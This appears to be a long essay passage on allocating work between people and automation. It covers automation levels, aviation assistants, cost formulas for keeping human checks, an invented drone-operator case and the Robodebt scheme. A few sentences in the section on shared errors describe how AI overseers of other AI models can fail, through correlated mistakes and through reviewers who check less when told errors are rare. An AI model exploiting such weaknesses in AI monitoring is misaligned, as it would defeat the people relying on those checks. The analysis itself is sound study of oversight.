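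### Who controls, and what they control

In 2026, Lundberg and colleagues assessed six aviation assistants with a matrix that sets the levels of automation against the six levels of control. Unlike the scales above, the matrix therefore shows what kind of thinking the machine has taken over. It came out of HAIKU, a European project on AI assistants in aviation. CORDIS's *Human AI teaming Knowledge and Understanding for aviation safety* describes the project as working on six uses, from cockpits to airport hygiene.

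To use the matrix, the analyst takes one important scenario, lists what the person and the AI each do in it, and places each item by its level of control and its level of automation. Lundberg and colleagues did this in online workshops and found that the matrix showed what was being controlled as well as who had control.

Two of the assistants that Kirwan describes show why this is worth doing. COMBI offers the crew up to three airports and leaves the choice to them, which is level 3 on the ten-step scale. The runway assistant carries out its suggestion unless the controller objects, which is level 6. The runway assistant is therefore more automated, but COMBI works at a higher level of control. It weighs fuel against passengers' connections and the airline's contracts, and such trade-offs are on level 4 of the levels of control. The runway assistant mainly sequences aircraft to use the runway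 well, which is more like fitting a plan to the traffic on level 2. The matrix shows why it matters so much that COMBI's designers let the crew question the selection. The crew could otherwise choose among three airports without ever learning what COMBI gave up to arrive at them.

The matrix describes a design but gives no rule for choosing between cells. Analysts may disagree about where an activity belongs, as they may with the Score. The matrix is most useful for catching a proposal that looks modest on only one dimension.

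So far, the designer has set one degree of automation for each activity in advance, but the degree can also change with the situation. CODA, a prototype assistant for air traffic controllers, takes on non-critical tasks depending on the circumstances, so that the controller's workload stays steadier when traffic peaks. The controller remains responsible for keeping aircraft safely apart.

Another HAIKU prototype, FOCUS, responds to the pilot's state. A lightning strike or similar shock can impair a pilot's thinking for about 20 seconds. FOCUS detects this from signs such as breathing, heart rate and skin conductance, tracks where the pilot is looking and highlights the instrument that needs attention. The pilot remains in charge and can switch the help off. Kirwan reports that in two simulations with airline pilots, FOCUS helped them quickly regain their grasp of the situation.

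The case for changing the degree of automation during the work is strong when the need is brief and easy to recognise, as it is here. But doing so has drawbacks that a fixed degree avoids. The operator has to know at every moment who is doing what, and should not have to find out when the workload is greatest. Someone has to design how the task is handed back as well as how it is handed over. Monitoring a pilot's heart also creates a medical record, which could affect the pilot's licence, so some pilots may prefer to do without the help.

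### Six of Sam's activities

The table applies the test to six activities that Sam does or might do, ordered from the lowest level of control to the highest. The entries are judgements about an imagined job, and another designer could defend different ones. The last column uses the levels of the ten-step scale.

| Activity and level of control | Could a computer do it? | Should it? | Degree of automation |
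|---|---|---|---|
| Keep single drones from colliding (1) | Yes, and faster than Sam | Yes, because steering would leave her no time to plan | All of it (level 10) |
| Find where routes conflict (2) | Yes, from positions and speeds | Yes, if Sam still sees where and what kind they are | All of it, always with a report (level 7) |
| Move drones away from an ambulance helicopter (2) | Mostly, but the landing place may change | Yes, under priorities that people have agreed | Acts unless Sam vetoes it (level 6) |
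| Choose a type of restriction (3) | Yes, among plans it already has | Partly, because restrictions cost other people time and access | Offers a few options (level 3) |
| Set the number of conflicts that is too many (4) | Only if someone tells it what to weigh | No, this belongs to those who answer for safety and delays | None (level 1) |
| Decide what kind of problem this is (6) | Doubtful, since it has data only on what it measures | No, though it could supply other data | None (level 1) |

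The helicopter is the hardest entry. To choose between levels 5 and 6, the designer should compare what could go wrong if Sam doesn't respond. Moving the drones unnecessarily would make some parcels late, but leaving them in place when they should have moved could cause a collision with a helicopter carrying a patient. Acting without her is clearly the better default here, but it could easily be the worse one for a new restriction over a hospital that might block other emergency traffic. A veto is also only useful if Sam has enough time to use it and can exempt particular drones; otherwise, the accurate entry would be level 7.

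The table leaves out comparing the traffic with the limit for conflicts, which is arithmetic a computer can do continuously. If the answer to whether an activity should be automated is "some of it", the designer has probably put two activities in one row.

In the table, the degree of automation mostly falls as the level of control rises. That is a reasonable starting point, but the designer still has to go through the rows one by one. COMBI shows that a computer can be useful on level 4, and the helicopter gets less automation than finding conflicts, although both are on level 2.

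### Automating one activity changes the others

Dekker and Woods (2002) raise a serious objection to tables like this one in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?*. The title refers to Fitts-style lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". They argue that dividing work into tasks and assigning each to a person or a machine wrongly assumes that a machine can take over one task without changing the rest. In their view, the important effects of automation are changes in the kind of work people do, and new technology forces people to adapt their skills and routines. They would ask how people and machines can get along together instead of who does what.

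DEMA is a small example of this. The third concept takes over only the repeated testing of one route, yet the controller's job changes from keeping an eye on a flight to giving an instruction and later responding to a message. After half an hour, the controller may have to work out again what that flight was doing. The controller must also remember what DEMA is monitoring, a new activity that nobody had listed.

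The change may go unnoticed because the person still makes the final decision. Holmberg, Riveiro and Ziemke argue that designers who mean to support a decision with AI often automate it unintentionally. When the system replaces a person's analysis, the person risks becoming a passive supervisor who reflects less and examines less critically. In Sam's table, the computer finds the conflicts and offers a few restrictions. Each entry is defensible, but together they could leave her choosing a restriction for traffic she has not really looked at.

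A designer also cannot rely on the chosen level of automation to predict how well the work will go. Drawing on twenty years of realistic simulator studies, Jamieson and Skraaning report that human factors models have been of little use for predicting performance.

Designers still need a list of tasks, even though the objection is right about what such a list can predict, because whoever builds the system will assign every activity to somebody, if only by accident. The designer can use the table as a first draft, put a prototype in front of operators and then record a new Score with the automation in place. There will be new activities, such as checking the assistant's suggestions, correcting it or wondering what it is about to do. The could-and-should test applies to these too. If they take as much effort as the old ones, or need a skill that the operator no longer practises, the designer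 should change the degree of automation or abandon it. The DEMA researchers completed most of this process in a single day, when the controllers' reactions to two prototypes led to a third that none of them had in mind beforehand.

### High automation with high human control

Another weakness of the ten-step scale is that every gain for the computer appears as a loss for the person. Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, puts human control and computer automation on separate axes, so a design can have a lot of both. One of his examples is a phone camera, which automatically sets the exposure and focus and steadies the picture, while the person decides what to photograph, from where and when. This gives people more control over their photographs than they would have with a manual camera they could not operate properly.

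Sam's geofence fits this description. She draws one shape on the map, and the delivery services replan the routes of all their drones around it. Without automation she could not redirect a whole fleet in under a minute. Lundberg and colleagues say that automation always both enables and constrains, and they describe geofences and flight levels as leverage points, places where a person can change what an automated system does. A designer using the second axis therefore looks for the new leverage points that the automation creates, and for the level of control each one is on. The ten levels leave these out.

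Sam can act only at those points. She can move a fleet but cannot steer a single drone in it, and she cannot create a tube of airspace unless the designers provided for one. A person with a screen full of controls may still have little control, because all of them may work on the same level.

Shneiderman's argument holds for whole systems, where the machine can do one activity and the person another. It helps less with a single decision, such as whether these drones should change altitude now. The computer either waits for Sam's approval or goes ahead without it. Adding a second axis doesn't let her have the final say without making the drones wait, so the designer has to work out whether her check catches enough mistakes to justify the delay.

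## How to calculate whether a human check is worth keeping

Suppose a computer proposes changes to the drones' altitudes, a second program blocks the changes it recognises as harmful, and Sam must approve each remaining change before it takes effect. Her check takes time and keeps the drones waiting. Whether it is worth keeping depends on five quantities, shown here with invented values.

| Symbol | Meaning | Invented value |
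|---|---|---|
| q | Share of proposed changes that are harmful | 1 in 1,000 |
| a | Share of harmful changes that the program catches | 0.9 |
| h | Share of harmful changes that Sam catches | 0.6 |
| c | Cost of one review by Sam | €0.50 |
| L | Loss from one harmful change that nobody catches | Unknown |

The program misses a share 1 − a of the harmful changes, so without Sam the expected loss per change is q(1 − a)L. With her, it falls to q(1 − a)(1 − h)L, but her employer also pays c. Her check therefore pays for itself when

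q(1 − a)hL > c

With the values in the table, q(1 − a)h is 0.00006, so Sam catches one harmful change for about every 16,700 changes she reviews. At €0.50 a review, each catch costs about €8,300, and the check is worth keeping only if a harmful change would do more damage than that. This is certainly true of a collision with an ambulance helicopter, but probably not of a batch of late parcels.

Now suppose the program improves and catches 99% of harmful changes. Sam is as good at her job as before, but she has to review about 167,000 changes to find one that the program missed. The harm each catch must prevent to justify the cost of her reviews therefore rises to about €83,000. Each improvement in the program strengthens the case for removing the human check.

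Sam will also block some harmless changes. If she wrongly blocks one in 200, and each mistake causes €20 of delay, this adds about €0.10 to the cost of a review and raises the original bar from €8,300 to €10,000.

*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) derives a similar rule for software that reads fields from financial documents. A person should review a field if the software's probability of being right is below 1 − e − c/L, where e is the chance that the field is still wrong after review, c is the cost of a review and L is the cost of an error. If e is 2%, a review costs €0.50 and an error costs €100 (again invented numbers), the threshold is 97.5%. If an error costs only €10, the threshold falls to 93%, so different fields may need different thresholds. With e at 2%, even a free review does harm on average once the software is right more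 than 98% of the time, because the reviewer leaves or introduces more errors than the software makes.

### When the person and the machine miss the same things

Multiplying 1 − a by h is correct only if the two sets of errors are independent, meaning that Sam is as likely to catch a harmful change that the program misses as one that it catches. Suppose she catches 65% of the harmful changes the program catches but only 15% of those it misses. Her overall catch rate is still 60%, so a test on a mixture of harmful changes would not reveal the problem. But only the 15% matters for a check behind the program, and the bar rises from €8,300 to about €33,000. If she instead catches 90% of what the program misses, with the same overall rate, the bar falls to about €5,600.

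Human and AI errors overlap partly because some cases are hard for both. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) proposes a way to audit the errors that clinicians and language models share. It cites evidence from breast screening that the lesions radiologists find difficult are also difficult for AI, and adds that current reporting standards for clinical AI do not seem to require measuring this overlap case by case.

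A wrong answer from the machine can also mislead the person checking it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. In it, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. The suggestions were simulated and often wrong, so the drop might be smaller in a clinic. Still, a designer who measures h without showing people the machine's answer will probably overestimate h.

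A good reputation may lower h too. In an experiment in *Counting the Bandages* (2026), AI reviewers checked AI-written drafts, 30% of which contained errors. A reviewer told that the rate was 3% looked up fewer facts and let more errors through.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that AI models make more similar mistakes as they become more capable, even after allowing for the agreement expected from their accuracy. If a designer replaces Sam with a second model because its reviews cost almost nothing, that model can therefore have an excellent catch rate overall but a poor one for the harmful changes that the first model misses.

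The value of a human check also depends on the machine's settings. *Systems with Human Monitors*, an early analysis of automated alarms, models the person and the machine as two noisy detectors with partly correlated errors. It shows that the best alarm threshold for the machine alone is not the best for the pair. A designer who tunes the program before considering what Sam adds may therefore underestimate her contribution.

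### When pairs do worse than either alone

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled the results of 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI.

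The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI were better at the task. When people were better, the pair beat both by 0.46 standard deviations, but when the AI was better, the pair fell short of it by 0.54. Cabrera and colleagues, whose study is included in the analysis, found both patterns with the same interface and an equally accurate AI. At spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the pair 69%. At identifying birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the pair 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

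The experiments date from 2020 to mid-2023. AI has since overtaken people at many more tasks, so there are probably now more tasks where a person and an AI together do worse than the AI alone.

This is good evidence against letting the weaker party overrule the stronger, but weaker evidence against a check like Sam's. In more than 95% of the systems, the person saw the AI's suggestion and then made the final decision, so they could replace a right answer with a wrong one. Sam can only block a change. Her mistakes cause delay, which the formula can include in c, but they do not replace a harmless change with a harmful one. Blocking can also be dangerous, for example if the change was meant to clear the way for a helicopter.

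The experiments also gave people little chance to learn. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed the same 74 papers and found that only ten had any condition in which participants learned the correct answer after each case. Where participants saw the AI's explanations but not the outcomes, human–AI pairs did 0.31 standard deviations worse than the better party alone. Where they saw both, pairs did 0.30 better, although that estimate is uncertain and the true difference could be zero. None of the experiments varied the feedback, so other differences between them may explain the pattern. It would be easy to tell Sam afterwards which of her decisions were right.

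Judgements from people and machines can also be combined without either seeing the other's answer first. Berger and colleagues say that statistical combinations of independent judgements reliably beat both the person and the machine. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* reports that, in more than 40,000 diagnoses of over 2,100 written cases, groups of people and AI models beat either alone because people and models made different errors, which tended to cancel out.

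Pairing a person with an AI can save time and still not be worth it. *Counting the Bandages* works through an experiment in which researchers gave management consultants a task they had chosen because it was beyond GPT-4. Consultants without AI took 37.7 minutes on average and were right 84.5% of the time. Those with GPT-4 and a short introduction to prompting took 26.2 minutes and were right 60% of the time. They saved 11.5 minutes but were 24.5 percentage points more likely to be wrong, so using the AI was worthwhile only if a wrong answer was less harmful than losing about 47 minutes of work.

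### The value of noticing a wrong frame

So far, the calculation has assumed that the program and Sam are checking for the right kind of harm. But while approving altitude changes, Sam might notice that the ones that remove the most conflicts send drones low over a school playground. She would have noticed that the frame is wrong, because the program defines harm only as drones getting in each other's way and so doesn't count these changes as harmful.

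Let r be the chance that a review leads someone to notice this, and V the value of noticing. The check then pays when

q(1 − a)hL + rV > c

Suppose the program catches 99% of harmful changes and each one it misses costs €5,000. Sam's catches are worth about €0.03 per review, far less than the €0.50 each review costs. But if r is 1 in 100,000 and V is €100,000, noticing a wrong frame is worth another €1 per review, which makes the check worth keeping. This new term does not depend on a, so a better program does not reduce it.

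These numbers are invented too, and the answer depends on them. If r is one in a million, the extra term is worth €0.10 and the check again costs more than it brings in. Anyone who wants to keep a human check can choose an r and a V that justify it, so the designer should have some evidence for both, such as past cases where an operator questioned what the system was measuring.

That evidence is hard to get because r is so small. If the true value is 1 in 100,000, there is a 37% chance that 100,000 reviews will include no such case. Even when one occurs, the records may not show it. Sam might approve the change because it breaks no rule and then phone the city's planners, but the log would contain only the approval. If she blocks it, an evaluator who uses the program's definition of harm will count her most valuable decision as a false alarm, and she will look less accurate.

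V is difficult to measure because the frame determines what the system records. A count of conflicts in the air doesn't measure the value of keeping drones away from a playground. V also depends on who else would have noticed. If a parent would have complained a week later, Sam's observation is worth only the harm avoided in that week.

### Reviewing a sample

A harmful change happens once, so Sam has to see that particular change to stop it. A wrong frame affects thousands of changes, so she could notice it in any of them, and noticing it a second time adds little.

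Suppose the program proposes a million changes a year, all within the same wrong frame, and r, V and c are as before. If Sam reviews every change, she will almost certainly notice the problem, but the reviews cost €500,000 and noticing is worth only €100,000. If she reviews 70,000 changes chosen at random, the reviews cost €35,000 and she has about a 50% chance of noticing, which is worth €50,000. The sample therefore gains about €15,000, while the full review loses about €400,000. The figure of €1 per review was correct for the first few reviews but too high for the rest.

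If Sam reviews only a sample, she will tend to notice problems later, and harm may build up in the meantime. A sample also does little to stop individual harmful changes, so she should still review every change of any kind whose L is above the bar.

The designer should choose at least part of the sample at random. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) proves that an organisation with a limited budget saves most by reviewing the cases with the largest expected saving, and that each further review saves less than the one before. Choosing cases this way is sensible for ordinary errors, but the software estimates the saving from errors it was designed to detect, so the drones over the playground might never rank high enough to be reviewed.

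*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates errors in US food aid and gives some support for mixing the two kinds of review. It assumes that ordinary checks by staff can correct errors that the AI can't detect. If 80% of those checks succeeded, they brought all 27 jurisdictions below the target error rate, both alone and combined with AI flags, but alone they cost a median of 2.8 times as much as the combination. The simulation covers only payment errors, so it offers little evidence of how often staff would notice that the programme was measuring the wrong thing.

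### Choosing between the person and the machine

Published models of this decision differ in what they compare and which costs they count, but none of those below includes r or V.

*Human versus automation in responding to failures* (Sheridan and Parasuraman, 2000) compares the expected value of having a person or a machine detect failures. The analyst needs to know how often each misses a failure or raises a false alarm, what right and wrong decisions are worth, and how common failures are.

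Whether a person or a machine is the better choice can depend on how common failures are. In an invented example, a missed failure costs €10,000 and a false alarm €50. A person misses 20% of failures and raises a false alarm in one of every 1,000 normal cases, while a machine misses 5% and raises a false alarm in one of every 50. If one case in 1,000 is a failure, the person's errors cost about €2.05 per case and the machine's €1.50. If failures are ten times rarer, the person's errors cost €0.25 and the machine's €1.05, nearly all of it from false alarms. Sheridan and Parasuraman also discuss criteria other than expected value, which an analyst might well prefer if a single failure could be catastrophic.

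Their method gives the whole task to one party, whereas learning to defer, a branch of machine learning, makes the choice separately for each case. In *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020), the system uses past cases and samples of an expert's decisions to train a classifier, which predicts the answer, and a "rejector", which decides whether to use that prediction or ask the expert. In effect, the rejector compares how likely the classifier and the expert are to be right about that case. *Principled Approaches for Learning to Defer with Multiple Experts* (2023) adds a fixed fee for asking an expert and a penalty if the expert is wrong, which correspond to c and L.

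*Sample Efficient Learning of Predictors that Complement Humans* (Charusaie, Mozannar and colleagues, 2022) shows the benefit of training a model to cover the expert's weaknesses instead of training it for the lowest average error. Such a model could do worse than another when tested alone and still give better results when paired with the expert.

The method makes two assumptions that matter for Sam. According to *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026), the standard version treats the expert's ability as constant, although people can improve with practice or lose a skill they rarely use. It also assumes that the designer fixes the possible answers in advance. If the only options are "conflict" and "no conflict", the system can learn exactly when to ask Sam, but she cannot answer that the system should be looking at the playground.

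*The Stochastic Gap* (2026) applies a similar calculation to AI agents. It adds up the cost of the steps an agent takes alone, the higher cost of those it passes to a person, and a penalty for the agent's errors. Passing on fewer steps saves money but exposes the organisation to more errors. The penalty applies only to steps the agent takes alone, so the formula leaves out the cost of people's mistakes and will tend to overstate the value of human review.

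### When partial automation is cheapest

*Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026) examines how much of a task a company should automate to minimise its costs. Training an AI to be fairly accurate is often cheap, but each further gain in accuracy costs more than the last. The company should therefore stop improving the AI when the next gain would cost more than the labour it saves, and leave the rest of the task to people.

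One way to calculate the labour saved is to measure how much uncertainty about the right answer a worker has to remove. If the AI removes 80% of it, the assumption is that it saves 80% of the worker's time. By this calculation, an AI with a fairly small model and training set saves about 80% of the work of sorting images into two classes, but only 35% of the work of sorting them into 500.

They applied this to 420 tasks that computer vision could at least partly do. If each company builds its own system, it is worth automating work that accounts for 10.8% of the pay for these tasks, 8.4% partially and 2.4% fully. If one system serves the whole economy, it is worth fully automating work that accounts for 95.8% of that pay, because all the users share the cost of building the system.

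Li and colleagues conclude that partial automation is often the lasting outcome rather than a step towards full automation. Their figures support this for systems that one company builds for itself, but not for widely shared ones. They call the economy-wide case an upper bound, but note that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already sell many companies access to shared language models.

The model counts only the labour saved. It takes the set of tasks as fixed and treats human and AI work as perfect substitutes, so a person is useful for finishing what the AI cannot do cheaply. Catching an unusual error or questioning the task adds nothing to the model's result.

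### When the cheapest agent takes the whole task

Banerjee, Singh and Bandyopadhyay (2026), in *The Human-AI Substitution Principle*, give each person and each AI a "risk-adjusted cost", which is the direct cost plus a charge for risk. For AI, the risks are unreliability, breaking the law and damage to the organisation's reputation. The total cost of a task is the sum of these costs, weighted by the share of the task that each person or AI does.

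Because of that weighting, the cheapest agent should do the whole task. Suppose a person costs €10 plus a €1 risk charge, and an AI costs €2 plus an €8 risk charge. The AI is €1 cheaper in total, so the more of the task it does, the more the organisation saves. If the AI's risk charge rises to €10, the person should do everything. Splitting the task makes sense only if the total costs are equal or a rule requires it, although an organisation may still give some tasks to people and others to AI.

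If a rule requires people to do at least 20% of the task and the AI is cheaper, the best allocation gives them exactly 20%. Without such a rule, an organisation that has replaced the person never has a reason to bring them back, provided the AI's cost does not rise, the human cost stays fixed and switching costs are negligible. Banerjee and colleagues present these results as consequences of their assumptions, not as forecasts.

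The assumption that costs add up excludes the kind of check Sam performs. She and the program examine the same change, and the value of her check depends on what the program misses, which is why the first formula multiplies 1 − a by h. In a model where each agent does a separate share of the work, a second look has no value of its own. Banerjee and colleagues also take the task as given, so in their model a person can be cheaper or less risky than the AI but can't discover that the organisation has chosen the wrong task.

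## How optimising within one frame removes the human

All the formulas for deciding whether to keep Sam's check start from a definition of harm that somebody has already chosen. Lundberg and colleagues warn that designers may be tempted to leave that choice alone. Once designers see crossing drones as a conflict problem, they can keep resolving conflicts without asking whether that is the right way to see the situation. The next step is to optimise for fewer conflicts, which may mean automating more of the operator's work on levels 3 to 6, from choosing plans to deciding what kind of situation this is. In an extreme case, the operator is out of the loop altogether.

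Someone watching the traffic might not notice any difference, because the computer would look for conflicts, judge whether there were too many and add geofences, much as the operator did in the recorded episode. But the operator's own job would change completely. To regain some control, she would need to see how the computer reaches its decisions and have new leverage points where she could change them.

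The warning takes up one paragraph of the study's discussion and is heavily hedged. The researchers did not observe a team automating the work over several years, so the warning is a hypothesis about how design teams behave.

They say designers could remove the person while designing the system, or developers could do it later, a piece at a time, by adding heuristics (rules of thumb) or machine learning. The first way probably leaves a document proposing to run the traffic without an operator, and a regulator can object to that. The second may leave only release notes, each describing a smaller change. But it also leaves operators who remember doing the job and can say what is missing, unlike a system that never had an operator.

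### Five releases of a drone system

The study does not explain why optimising should push out the operator in particular. An example with invented numbers shows how it could.

The team that maintains Sam's system sees the problem as conflicts in the air, so it counts the conflicts that still happen each day. It also measures how long drones wait for Sam, and its statistics record almost nothing else about her work. The software predicts 400 conflicts a day, and each of Sam's decisions keeps drones waiting for 45 seconds.

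| Release | What the developers change | Sam's decisions per day | Waiting time per day | Conflicts per day | Homes under busy low routes (nobody counts these) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Software marks conflicts and Sam resolves them | 400 | 5 hours | 60 | 300 |
| 2 | Fixed rules resolve the simple ones | 160 | 2 hours | 45 | 700 |
| 3 | A model trained on Sam's decisions acts when it is at least 95% sure | 40 | 30 minutes | 32 | 1,500 |
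| 4 | The threshold falls to 80% | 8 | 6 minutes | 26 | 2,400 |
| 5 | The model decides everything | 0 | None | 24 | 2,600 |

The rules in release 2 cover the cases that Sam nearly always resolves by moving one fleet down. The rules make that move immediately, which gives Sam more time for the harder cases, so conflicts fall.

For release 3, the developers train a model on Sam's log, which records each conflict, the options on her screen and the one she chose. Every option was a way of resolving a conflict, so the model cannot learn any other kind of response. Some of Sam's other knowledge gets into the log by accident. She used to send a fleet up instead of down over certain streets because of the noise, and a model that only copied her choices would pick up part of that habit. But the log doesn't record her reasons. Climbing uses more energy, and if it also led to slightly more conflicts,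 developers who grade her decisions by the conflicts that followed would remove these choices from the training data as mistakes.

Sam now sees only the 40 cases a day in which the model has low confidence. The model has high confidence when it sends a fleet low over a row of houses, so she no longer sees those cases. The developers test the model on her 40 cases, find that it does about as well as she does, and lower the threshold, which leaves her with eight decisions a day. If her working day costs €300, each decision cost €0.75 in release 1 and costs €37.50 in release 4. Applied to the figures the team collects, the cost formula for a human check now favours removing her.

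Nobody in this story is careless, and the fall from 60 conflicts a day to 24 is a gain in safety. Anyone who wanted to bring Sam back for the sake of the old procedure would have to justify 36 more conflicts a day. But the number of homes under busy low routes has risen from 300 to 2,600, because moving one fleet down is the easiest way to keep two fleets apart and the software does it whenever it can.

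The developers never decided to automate framing (level 6), and they wrote no code for it. In release 2 they had the software choose the plan (level 3), and later they also had it judge when to step in (level 4). Sam had occasionally asked herself what kind of problem this was, but nobody asked after she stopped looking at the traffic.

### What the operator cannot see or ask for

Sam might have missed the noise even in release 1, because her map does not show it. In the recorded episode, the simulator drew crosses on an aerial photograph wherever it predicted a conflict, which strongly suggested that the task was to remove the crosses. The photograph was of little use for that. Lundberg and colleagues think a simpler map would probably be clearer and more efficient for resolving conflicts, whereas extra layers for crowds or noise would make it easier to think about people on the ground.

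If a designer tested both maps by timing how fast operators resolve conflicts, the simpler map would probably win. The test would be sound, but it would measure only speed, so anything an operator might notice on the other map would not count in that map's favour.

The available controls can restrict people in a similar way. Even if Sam can see that the ambulance helicopter needs a tube of airspace, a system built for free flight has no way to provide one. The researchers say that building their simulator around a grid of tubes would have made it easier for a controller to suggest a tube and for the designers to choose one. They already knew of the idea, having written another scenario in which drones followed such a grid, rather like roads.

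Lundberg and colleagues go further and argue that a system limits what people can imagine doing as well as what they can do. That is harder to establish from this case, since one of the participants came up with the helicopter problem, and the researchers also say that simulations help people to imagine alternatives together. The narrower claim, that the controls limit what people can do, is enough for the mechanism to work. A large change of frame can require equally large changes in what the automation can do. In release 1, adding tubes would mean new software for Sam's screen and the delivery services. By release 5, the developers would also have to retrain a model whose training data included no tubes, and they would have no recent human decisions to train it on. Each release therefore makes it more work to act on a new frame, even if somebody thinks of one.

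### Robodebt

Through its Robodebt scheme, the Australian government did something similar to people who had received welfare payments. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry led by Catherine Holmes, made 57 recommendations. Except where another source is named, the account below is based on the overview of the commission's findings reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023).

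People on these benefits report their earnings every fortnight, because the law bases each fortnight's payment on what they actually earned in it. The Department of Human Services, which made the payments through its Centrelink programme, also had tax office figures for what employers had paid each person over a longer period, often a whole year. The two sets of figures sometimes disagreed.

Glenn (2017), the acting Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the government, reported on the scheme in *Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system*. He put the number of discrepancies at roughly 300,000 a year, and officers had time to investigate only the 20,000 that looked most serious. An officer would read the file, contact the person and, if necessary, use legal powers to get payroll records from the employer. According to *Lessons learnt about digital transformation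 and public administration* (Meers, Durvasula and colleagues), the guidelines allowed officers to spread annual earnings evenly over the period only after they had tried every other way of finding the real figures.

The new scheme began as a way to save money. The government expected to save A$1.7 billion over five years from a package of welfare measures, with most of the savings coming from this scheme. The minister, Scott Morrison, said he planned to be a "strong welfare cop on the beat".

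| | When officers investigated | Under the automated system |
|---|---|---|
| What a discrepancy meant | A reason to ask questions | A debt, unless the person could show otherwise |
| Who had to find the earnings records | Often the officer, from the employer | The person, sometimes for work five years earlier |
| When the department averaged earnings | As a last resort | Whenever the person gave no figures that the system accepted |
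| Volume | About 20,000 investigations a year | About 20,000 letters a week |

An invented case shows the error. A woman earns A$13,000 from July to December, loses her job, and claims benefits from January to June. She reports all of this correctly. The software spreads her earnings over the 26 fortnights of the financial year, which gives A$500 a fortnight, and so counts A$500 as undeclared in each of the 13 fortnights when she had no work. An officer who phoned her would have cleared this up in a few minutes.

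The department planned about 783,000 of these reviews for 2016–17, 39 times the previous number. Meers and colleagues, who worked in the Ombudsman's office, call the decision to accept averaged earnings "fundamental to the efficiency and scale of the system", because officers no longer had to step in and obtain the actual figures.

The 2015 pilots gave an early warning, as only about 40% of people contacted the department. According to Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*, the Royal Commission concluded that if this happened at full scale, 60% of the planned reviews would end in debts that were probably inaccurate. The actual result was worse, as by late January 2017 the department's own figures showed that 76% of the people who had been through the online system, 99,404 of them, had debts based on averaging.

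Glenn describes one of the people who complained, a student with several casual jobs whom he calls Ms C. The system calculated that she owed A$4,386.09. A debt collector demanded immediate payment while she was still asking for a reassessment, and she later told the minister that she had lost her job because of the stress. When someone at the department reassessed the debt by hand, it came to A$507.55. Her case is an example of the kind of mistake a manual check could catch, though we can't infer the size of the typical error from a single complaint.

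It took years to correct the scheme:

- **Late 2014:** Lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for the policy, warned that averaging might not be consistent with the law.
- **September 2016:** The automated system went into full operation.
- **December 2016:** Newspapers were full of wrong debts, and the Australian Council of Social Service wrote to the minister to explain what averaging was doing.
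- **August 2018:** Outside solicitors wrote in a draft advice that the department could not use averaging in this way. Nobody acted on it.
- **September 2019:** The Solicitor-General, faced with a case in the Federal Court, gave much the same advice.
- **November 2019:** The government announced that it would stop raising debts on averaged earnings alone.

In 2020 the Australian government agreed to repay A$746 million to some 381,000 people and cancel A$1.751 billion in debts. After a further settlement, SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) put the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion.

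### What the mechanism explains about Robodebt

The measure worked much as the count of conflicts did in Sam's system. According to the extracts that Self Employed Australia selected, the people running the scheme judged its success by reviews completed and money saved, and did not consider "whether it should, or even could, be done". The drone researchers' test for each activity uses almost the same words. During 2016, ministers' briefings reported record numbers of reviews and left out the staff's concerns. A whistleblower said that Centrelink did not let officers compare the system's results with evidence that people had already supplied. The official response was that the whistleblower's claims were incorrect, although the department also found it necessary to add a manual check.

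The Ombudsman's investigation also stayed largely within the frame. Glenn was satisfied that the debts were accurate "based on the information which is available" to the department at the time. This was reasonable as a statement about the arithmetic, but the available information was often a total for the year, and entitlement depended by law on income in each fortnight. He also rejected the claim that the system had a 20% error rate, because about 20% of reviews had also ended without a debt when officers did them. That comparison cannot detect a debt that the system wrongly confirmed because somebody had no payslips. Most of his recommendations were meant to improve the existing process through clearer letters, better support and more help with evidence.

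Robodebt differs from the drone example in other ways, since no model gradually learned to do the officers' work. Murray, Cheong and Paterson (2023), in *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt*, point out that the algorithm was fairly simple and its harms therefore predictable. The department rolled the system out in stages, but it had intended from the outset to keep officers out of most cases. Robodebt is therefore an example of removing people at the design stage, and it offers little evidence that a series of small improvements would also remove them.

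Lawyers, staff, welfare organisations and tribunal members all saw past the frame, but the department corrected the individual debts that tribunal members had overturned and went on averaging everyone else's earnings. The proposal to Cabinet did not mention averaging and falsely stated that the way of assessing income would stay the same. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that one official had intentionally misled another department while the proposal was being prepared, and that a second had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. It cleared the other four people it investigated of corrupt conduct. Dishonesty and the pressure for savings explain the scheme's long survival much better than a badly chosen measure does. Carney, in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, argues that later reforms protect people better but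 do little about the more powerful structural causes.

The role of automation is less clear than it first appears. Before the online system was ready, officers applied the new approach by hand to about 100,000 discrepancies. Having a person in the loop was not enough when that person's instructions were to treat the discrepancy as a debt. But Glenn notes that everyone who responded in that phase spoke to an officer who could listen, explain and use some judgement, and the online system took that away. IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* quotes the Royal Commission, which called the removal of the human element "a key factor in the harm it did". Most plausibly, politics and disregard for the law explain why the frame was chosen and why it survived, while automation explains why it hurt so many people, since the same bad rule would have reached far fewer at the old rate of 20,000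 cases a year.

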